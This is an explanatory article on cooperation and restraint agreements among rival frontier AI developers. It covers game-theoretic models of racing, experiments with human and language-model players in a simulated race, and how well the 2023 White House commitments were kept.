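# Cooperation agreements among frontier AI developers

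## What rival AI developers can agree on

Cooperation agreements among frontier AI developers are promises that rival companies make to one another about how they will build, test and release their most capable systems. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Most accounts of the field in late 2026 name four: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Meta and Microsoft also build AI systems, as do Chinese companies. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the leading American companies a few months apart and Chinese models six to twelve months behind them. With gaps that small, a delay of weeks can change which company is ahead.

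The companies compete for customers, capital, computing power and the people who can build the next model. Meta hired Ruoming Pang away from Apple with a package of more than $200 million, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) describes as the largest stock market debut in history. Much of the industry's money goes on computing power.

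In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list what a first mover can gain: customers who find switching inconvenient, secrets or patents that keep its product superior, and early access to hardware, data and talent if these run short. They also concede that coming second is sometimes better, since a follower can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that were true of AI, the problem described below would be much smaller.

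### Why a developer may not slow down alone

Many leaders of these companies say they want more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. One of his reasons was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then speed up the next round. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that leading figures at OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours.

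*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. But a developer that spends an extra six weeks on testing delays only itself, while the lower risk of disaster benefits everyone, including rivals that did not wait. Those rivals are free-riding, meaning that they benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves. They can also use the six weeks to catch up. A developer that expects this has a reason to skip the testing, and its rivals can reason the same way about it. The result is a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because it expects its rivals to do so, leaving all worse off.

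There is some evidence that developers who wait lose ground to competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic, quotes the share prospectus in which the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It also quotes Amodei's claim that holding back the company's Mythos model from February to June probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. Both statements come from the company, though a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

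Some evidence suggests that acting responsibly does not always put a developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its latest delay made headlines. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that investors did not think a six-week delay would hurt the company, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and so push rivals to copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take an interest in it. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear. Even if the effect is as strong as Amodei believes, it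 works best for practices that rivals can adopt without sacrificing much, which excludes giving up a lead. Amodei himself calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, described this predicament in the terms most later writers start from, calling responsible AI development a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting. When one company cuts safety to gain speed, it raises its own expected place in the race and lowers everyone else's, so the others cut safety too. They end up in roughly the same positions as if they had all been careful, but with riskier systems. Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, and Askell and her colleagues think the most plausible reason they don't race in this way is that regulation, liability and customers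 already make unsafe products expensive.

The paper puts the choice as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance, in a developer's eyes, that its rival will cooperate. Let *a* be the developer's payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the rival cooperates, and *d* if both defect. Cooperating is rational when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

Each of the paper's five conditions for cooperation changes one of these variables. High trust raises *p*, shared upside raises *a*, and low exposure raises *b*. Low advantage lowers *c*, the payoff for betraying a partner, and shared downside lowers *d*. Trust is not enough if defecting is better whatever the rival does (*c* exceeds *a*, and *d* exceeds *b*). The inequality then fails for every value of *p*, so an agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance through penalties or a share in the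 winner's profits.

Repeated dealings help companies cooperate, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. But Askell and colleagues say in a footnote that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single round, with less reason to cooperate. That possibility was remote in 2019, but it is now a practical worry if Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement. Formal models of racing cover it in more detail.

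Rival companies can agree not to compete on safety spending and still compete on everything else. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement dated 30 November 2026, says competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

### Six kinds of agreement

Felstead lists several forms that cooperation between AI companies could take, from testing each other's models to pausing development together. Two further ideas concern the end of the race to build advanced AI. In a stop-and-assist clause, which some writers call merge-and-assist, a company promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to building advanced AI and to help it instead. In a windfall clause, a company promises, before anyone knows who will win, to give away a share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large.

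| Kind of agreement | What the parties promise | What it costs them | Could an outsider see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pledge | To follow common principles or meet common milestones | Little at signing; staff time and some freedom of action later | Yes, if the pledge names an act and a date; hardly, if it names only an aim |
| Information sharing | To tell one another about incidents, near-misses and safety methods | Embarrassment, and the risk of helping a competitor | Rarely, since outsiders don't know what a company kept back |
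| Joint testing and research | To test one another's models, or to pool staff, money or computing power for safety work | Researchers' time, computing power and some secrecy | Partly: missing results are noticeable, shallow access is not |
| Stop-and-assist | To give up the race and help a rival that is about to win it | Possibly the whole business | A refusal, yes; but the parties can dispute whether the moment has come |
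| Profit sharing | To give away part of any extraordinary profits | Nothing unless the profits arrive, then a great deal | Mostly, if the company publishes audited accounts |
| Collective slowdown | To delay or limit training or release, for a set time or until safeguards meet a standard | Revenue, and ground lost to developers outside the agreement | Late releases, yes; secret training runs, not without inspectors |

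The wording of a joint pledge greatly affects what outsiders can check. The companies that signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 (SpaceX, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia) have since agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A reporter can find out in January whether they hired an auditor, but it is much harder to learn whether the auditor saw anything important. Information sharing is even harder to check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, runs an information-sharing arrangement, but Felstead found very few public details of how it works.

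The collective slowdown is the only one of the six that would directly give these executives the time they say they need. But it is costly from the first day, and a company could break it inside a data centre without outsiders noticing.

### One company's policy, a conditional promise, an agreement

Public debate uses the word "slowdown" for three different things.

A unilateral policy is a decision one company makes about its own conduct, regardless of what its rivals do. Safety frameworks are unilateral policies. Each is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and the developer can usually rewrite it alone. A conditional commitment is a promise that binds only if a stated event occurs or if rivals do the same. In a collective agreement, several companies make promises to each other, so a company that breaks its promise wrongs those that kept theirs.

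In a hypothetical case, three developers, Northfield, Calder and Osprey, are each about to train a new model. Northfield leads Calder by three months and plans to begin on 1 March, but its security team asks for six more weeks.

In the unilateral version, Northfield announces it will begin on 12 April instead. Calder and Osprey don't change their plans, so Northfield gives up nearly half its lead. If Northfield gets nervous in late March and begins early, it disappoints the public but doesn't break a promise to a competitor.

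In the conditional version, Northfield says that it will wait until 12 April if both rivals postpone their own runs by six weeks. Osprey doesn't respond, so Northfield begins on 1 March without breaking its commitment. This approach carries little risk for Northfield, but it is unlikely to slow anyone down because each company can wait for another to move first. An assurance contract is meant to solve this problem. It is a conditional commitment that takes effect for all signatories once enough of them have signed. Northfield might circulate a text that binds all three companies if all three sign by 15 February and binds nobody otherwise, so that Calder can sign without the risk of slowing down alone.

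In the collective version, the three companies sign an agreement to postpone their training runs by six weeks and let an inspector examine their computing records. Their order in the race stays the same, and they lose ground only to developers who did not sign. But the companies must agree on what counts as a training run, or one of them will continue its run under another name. They must also settle each company's original start date, since a company that expects to sign has a reason to claim an early date and then "postpone" to the one it wanted all along.

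On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would move the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large amount of data. The delay is unilateral and at least six weeks long. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. That is a fair complaint about verification, but it doesn't show that the delay is meaningless. Mathur reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, which would be hard to explain if the announcement were purely for show. Smaller internal research continues during the delay, as UA.News notes, and will make up some of the lost time.

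OpenAI made a conditional commitment in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. No rival promised anything in return. Tech Trenches describes a past Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as one the company would never have to keep.

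The endorsements of September 2026 were not a collective agreement. Berkowitz wrote of a day when "industry moguls vowed to limit themselves", but added that it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Anthropic's commitment that day was to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's staff, systems and training processes. OpenAI later made the same commitment. These matching policies create no obligations between the two companies, and either can drop its policy without the other's consent. In thezvi's judgement, neither has so far given evaluators the full access that the term "embedded evaluators" implies.

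### Treaties and regulation

An agreement between companies binds only the companies that sign it. A treaty binds states, which must then make the companies on their territory comply, while regulation reaches every company within a government's jurisdiction. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and that Amodei now wants an American law because he thinks only a legal mandate can ensure "universal compliance". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, answered Amodei's latest essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that the company calling for restraint is currently winning the race.

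David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, criticizes Amodei's plan for regulation as "regulatory capture", meaning rules whose costs large companies can absorb but small ones cannot. In September he had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Each company could do so on its own, but antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on, and Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating. A government can make an agreement easier by stating what it permits.

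Companies can escape a national law by moving abroad, as Askell and colleagues warn. A treaty could make that harder. Amodei's September plan has steps at three levels: a policy that Anthropic adopts alone, government-supported coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an understanding with governments such as China's.

Older industries offer some evidence that private agreements work better when a regulator backs them. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of self-regulation, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff inspect nuclear plants and spread good practice among their owners. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this is probably because the institute has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can monitor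 the programme and impose real sanctions, while Responsible Care has no such partner.

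## Why restraint among rivals is unstable

A regulator's backing matters most when each party to an agreement would gain by breaking it. Whether AI developers would gain this way depends on what they expect to earn by being careful and by racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of such situations, and they lead to very different advice.

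### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Take two developers, each of which can be careful or race. In a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs look like this, with the row developer's payoff first in each cell:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A developer gets 5 by racing instead of 3 by being careful if its rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had been careful.

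Now suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies. Every payoff that involves racing halves:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **Races** | 2.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A developer now earns less by racing against a careful rival than it would if both were careful, but racing is still its better choice if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to chase a hare alone. A developer that believes its rival will be careful with probability *p* should be careful when its expected payoff from care, 3*p*, exceeds its expected payoff from racing, 2.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*). This is true when *p* is above one half.

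In a stag hunt, the developers need reassurance, which an assurance contract can provide. In a prisoner's dilemma, only a change in the payoffs will help. People who defend the race by saying "if we don't build it, they will" often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disagrees and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of disaster. With the payoffs above, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when that chance reaches 40%, at which point racing against a careful rival is worth 5 × 0.6 = 3.

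Developers can also disagree about the danger, and in a stag hunt one optimist can be enough to make both race. Suppose one developer puts the chance of disaster at 10%. Racing then looks better to it whether its rival holds back (4.5 against 3) or races (0.9 against 0). The rival, which puts the chance at 50%, can work this out, so it races too and expects 0.5 instead of 0.

### What repetition can do

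Mutual restraint is more feasible in a prisoner's dilemma if the same companies play it repeatedly. Let *T* be a company's payoff from racing while its rival is careful, *R* its payoff when both are careful, and *P* its payoff when both race. The discount factor δ is the weight a company gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It is low if the company is impatient or thinks there may be no next round.

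Suppose each company is careful until the other races, and from then on races for ever. A company that stays careful earns *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + …, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). A company that cheats earns *T* once and *P* ever after, which adds up to *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Staying careful is at least as good when

*R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or one half. A perfectly patient company would therefore cheat if it thought the chance of another round was below one half.

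Recursive self-improvement makes this condition harder to meet. It makes the contest more like a single round. It also raises *T*, because whoever wins the decisive round may keep the lead for good. If *T* were 9 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to three quarters. The formula also assumes that a company notices cheating at once. Even when δ is high enough, cooperation is not guaranteed, because racing in every round remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing its own behaviour alone.

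### How much safety a leader can afford

Neither table accounts for the possibility that one company is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster.

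Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

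*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*)

With a lead (*D*) of 0.3 and enmity (*e*) of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In this model, giving companies a share in the winner's profits would reduce the risk by lowering *e*. The worst case is a tie, where *D* is zero and the leader takes no precautions. This is a concern because Amodei estimates that the leading American AI companies are only a few months apart.

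The model also implies that everyone can be less safe when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It is 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, but weak teams seldom win, so much of this risk-taking does no harm. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts its precautions if it sees a rival close behind. However, Armstrong and colleagues find that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little.

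This result depends on each team choosing only once. Teams can respond to what they learn only by adjusting their own safety, because there is no later round in which to punish or reward a rival.

### When safe play survives

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, spread the race over many rounds. In each round two teams share a benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. A team that plays Safe pays a cost *c* and moves at speed 1. A team that plays Unsafe pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *f* others discover what it is doing and it earns nothing in that round. The row team's payoff for one round is:

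| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | *b*/2 − *c* | (1 − *f*)·*b*/(*s* + 1) + *f·b* − *c* |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − *f*)·*s·b*/(*s* + 1) | (1 − *f*²)·*b*/2 |

With *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and no detection, a team that plays Safe earns 1.0 against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one, while a team that plays Unsafe earns 2.4 and 2.0. Unsafe play is therefore better against either kind of rival, and both teams earn more when both play Unsafe than when both play Safe. The only reason to play Safe is that, over the whole race, a team that always plays Unsafe has probability *p* of losing everything it has earned.

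The team that finishes first also wins a prize. When the race is short and the prize is very large, the round payoffs hardly matter and the results are simple to derive. Payoffs here are measured as a share of the prize per round. Two Safe teams get ½ each. If a Safe team races an Unsafe one, the Safe team gets nothing and the Unsafe team gets (1 − *p*)*s*. Two Unsafe teams get (1 − *p*)*s*/2 each.

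Both teams are better off with mutual safety when ½ > (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which means *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But safe play survives only if it also does better against a rival that is equally likely to play either way. That requires ½ > (1 − *p*)(*s* + *s*/2), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe teams are 50% faster (*s* = 1.5), the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. They simulate 100 teams that tend to copy whoever has earned more. In the dilemma zone, the teams drift to unsafe play, although everyone would earn more by being safe.

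Retaliation doesn't keep teams safe in a short race. When Han and his co-authors include teams that start Safe and then copy their rival's last move, the thresholds don't change, since a team that falls behind in the first round may never catch up. In a long race, where round-by-round earnings outweigh the prize, safe and retaliating teams usually prevail. Teams can then even be too cautious, because when the risk is low they would do better overall by moving faster.

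### A disaster that both companies share

In the main version of that model, the team that cuts corners bears the risk. But a catastrophe caused by AI might hit every developer, which gives even selfish companies a common interest in preventing one. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when that interest is strong enough to make two profit-maximizing firms hold back without government intervention.

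Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change its speed at any time. Its profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this danger as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would give endless racing the same value it has in the model. In the table, "pacing" means the firms keep level with safety research.

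| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = ½ | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two bounds | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing |

When both firms speed up, each gains only α − β, because its rival's progress reduces its profit. A firm that speeds up while its rival's pace stays the same gains the full α. Pacing can therefore last once the danger outweighs α − β, but racing stops being an equilibrium only when the danger outweighs α. The middle row is again a stag hunt, in which both firms would rather pace but neither can bring about mutual pacing by slowing down on its own.

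The model assumes that a disaster costs the firms only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to pace. The model also assumes that the firms know exactly where the safety threshold lies. Real developers don't, and the tables at the start of this section show the possible effects of disagreement about the danger. Faster safety research lowers both bounds, to 0.2 and 0.4 when *g* = 0.8, so joint safety work could make restraint easier to sustain as well as making the technology safer.

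Secrecy can also make restraint unstable, because companies use models internally before they release them. Suppose a rival sees each new model only after a fixed lag. A firm can then race unnoticed for the length of the lag. With *g* = ½, six months of hidden racing gives it a lead worth three months of top-speed progress, and the lead is permanent by the time its rival reacts. In the middle range of danger, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. If the danger is very low, pacing fails even with no lag, and if it is high enough, pacing lasts however long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the lag.

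Armstrong's team found that information made things worse, whereas in this model it makes them better. The results differ because this model lets developers respond to each other's actions. Frontier developers make decisions month after month, so this model usually fits them better. But a company that believes it is about to make a decisive breakthrough has little reason to fear retaliation, and in that case the older result becomes relevant again.

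### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the reasons to race. In the paper, three labs pass through a "takeoff" that starts with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and slower progress gives safety research more time.

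Gan's central quantity is the hurdle, the smallest reduction in hazard for which a lab would accept another month's delay. For a racing lab, the hurdle has three parts, which depend on the number of labs (*N*), the monthly discount rate (*r*), the prize's share of the industry's value (π) and how much arriving early helps a lab win (κ).

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Size, per month | Why it makes a lab hurry |
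|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | *r* | 0.25% | Profits arrive a month later |
| Hazard externality | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50% | The lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds |
| Contest | κ(*N* − 1)π | 7.5% | Each month's delay worsens its odds of winning the prize |

The total is about 8.3%, 33 times the hurdle the labs would apply if one common rule set their speed. Racing labs get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

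Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. None of these figures is a forecast, and the contest's huge share of the hurdle follows largely from the choice of κ.

A fairer test is to remove one cause at a time and see how far the risk falls. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share is 65%. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, that average drops to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. So the claim that labs race mainly for the prize holds only if the chance of catastrophe is very high.

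The common rule also nearly halts capability research, cutting it from half of each lab's computing power to 0.06%. A rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

In the model, if one lab slows to the common-rule pace, its two rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This drop of 18 percentage points is only 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves, but it is still large, which suggests that slowing down alone is not pointless.

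Gan also applies the model to the September accord with the White House, which provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, so the labs gain as much from hurrying as before. If the accord led every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing labs would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, the risk would be 4%.

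This may understate the value of the audits. In Gan's model, labs set their research share only once, so they can't respond when they learn that a rival has sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that kind of knowledge sustains restraint. But the accord doesn't require anyone to publish audit results, so rivals may never see the findings they would need to respond.

### More rivals, more risk

Restraint generally gets harder as more companies join the race. In Armstrong's example, the chance of disaster rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five, even when nobody knows anyone's capability. In the short race that Han's group studied, the conditions under which safe play survives disappear when more teams take part. In Gan's calculations, the hurdle rises from 5.0% a month for two labs to 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four.

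Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) focus on market structure in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of building artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which makes doom less likely but delays arrival. They find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, so the technology arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom.

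They also find a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence and above which they race even though achieving it has negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up arrival, but the effect on the probability of doom also depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in one market and increase it in another.

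Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list mergers, resource regulation, commitment devices and cautious public developers among the policies that can help in some circumstances. A drawback of mergers is that fewer companies would control the technology.

### People and language models in the same race

Two experiments put players in a small version of the Han group's race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of people play the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

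In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe moves them one and a half, with the round payoffs of 1.0, 0.6, 2.4 and 2.0 worked out above. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averages nine rounds. The player in front at the end wins 100 points, and a tie splits them. But the winner may lose everything, with a probability equal to their share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk, which the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

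The temptation to choose Unsafe is strong. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe in just one round against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize and, even with the maximum risk at 90%, has only a 10% chance of losing it, for an average of about 99 points. If both players choose Unsafe in every round, they average about 7.

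Fernández Domingos and Han's two main preregistered predictions were that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, and that more risk-tolerant people would play Unsafe more often. The data supported neither. People chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The clearest of the other patterns the researchers found was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. There was weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often. In the full analysis this effect was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first move. It also depended on what the player had done in the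 previous round. These findings were exploratory, so they should be tested again before anyone bases policy on them.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the language models varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average, but its individual games followed different patterns from people's.

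A model's choices can depend on the information and descriptions in its prompt, so they do not show that some models are more safety-minded than others. In tests by Pham and colleagues, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Giving it the correct arithmetic for each move raised its rate of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it trailed than when it led, but the pattern reversed when the prompt described its executive as a bold risk-taker.

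A game like this can test whether people behave as the models assume, and here the players reacted more to their opponent than to the stated level of risk. If executives respond the same way, a rival's visible restraint may influence them more than another warning about catastrophe. The game can't show how often companies cut corners, because the experimenters chose the prize, the speed advantage and the danger. Companies also have boards, lawyers and regulators, and they can negotiate, while the players could only choose Safe or Unsafe.

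### The race to the top

In all these models, a careful developer loses ground or money. Amodei's "Race to the Top" challenges that assumption, arguing that care benefits a developer if customers and recruits prefer responsible companies. The models can't be used to refute this argument because they leave out such benefits. In Gan's model, for instance, labs earn nothing from serving customers during the race.

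The effect of rewarding careful developers depends on the size of the reward. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section, a bonus of more than 2 makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does, which removes the dilemma. A bonus of less than 1 changes nothing. Between 1 and 2, each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one company builds a reputation for safety while the other races ahead. This is good business for both but doesn't slow frontier development.

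The real bonus may be small. thezvi has doubts about what recruits tell Anthropic, and customers can reward only what they notice, such as a model that leaks no data and makes few mistakes. A lower chance of catastrophe is much harder to notice, and most of its benefit goes to people who aren't customers.

The prize also makes restraint harder to sustain. In the experimental game, a bonus of 1.4 points a round would cancel the immediate advantage of playing Unsafe, but a player could still win the whole 100-point prize instead of half by getting half a step ahead. A good reputation takes time to bring benefits, so it is least valuable to a company that expects the race to end soon.

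## Joint public pledges and how well they were kept

Joint pledges are meant to penalize carelessness before any disaster happens. Several companies sign the same public text, so journalists, customers and employees can compare each company's actions with its promises. In Askell and colleagues' inequality, the embarrassment of breaking a pledge should lower *c*, the payoff for defecting while rivals cooperate. Legislators can also turn the text into law later. The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect.

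Public embarrassment enforces a pledge only if it falls on the company that broke the pledge. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A company that breaks a pledge then damages its rivals' reputations along with its own, but keeps the time or money it saved.

### The White House commitments

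Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Some of the eight commitments involved specific actions that an outsider could look for. The companies promised to let outside experts as well as their own staff red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour. They also promised bounties or prizes for outsiders who report flaws, and public reports on what their models can and can't do. Other wording was so vague that almost anything would satisfy it, such as a general commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams".

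The text set no deadline, and no one was responsible for monitoring compliance. The July version also covered only models more powerful than the best then available, so a company behind the frontier could sign without having any models the promises applied to. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored each of the 480 combinations separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple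 came last with 13%. Results varied even more from promise to promise:

| Promise | Result | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 companies | Companies also advertise their models this way |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 of 16 companies | Membership of a US government consortium was enough |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | Average of 92% | Half the companies made no such models; the other half averaged 84% |
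| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average of 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | Average of 17% | Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 companies | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 companies | Only Anthropic mentioned one |

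Model weights are the trained parameters, and anyone who steals them has the model. The paper gives the average score for protecting them as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because eleven of the scores are zero and none is above 66.7%, so the average can't exceed 21%.

Companies did best on promises that took little money or effort or helped sell their products, and worst on those that would have let outsiders look inside the company or required it to describe its security. MIT Technology Review found a similar pattern in 2024 by a different method, asking the seven original signatories what they had done. Six replied, and Wang and colleagues summarize their answers as showing more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information or rewarding outsiders who report problems.

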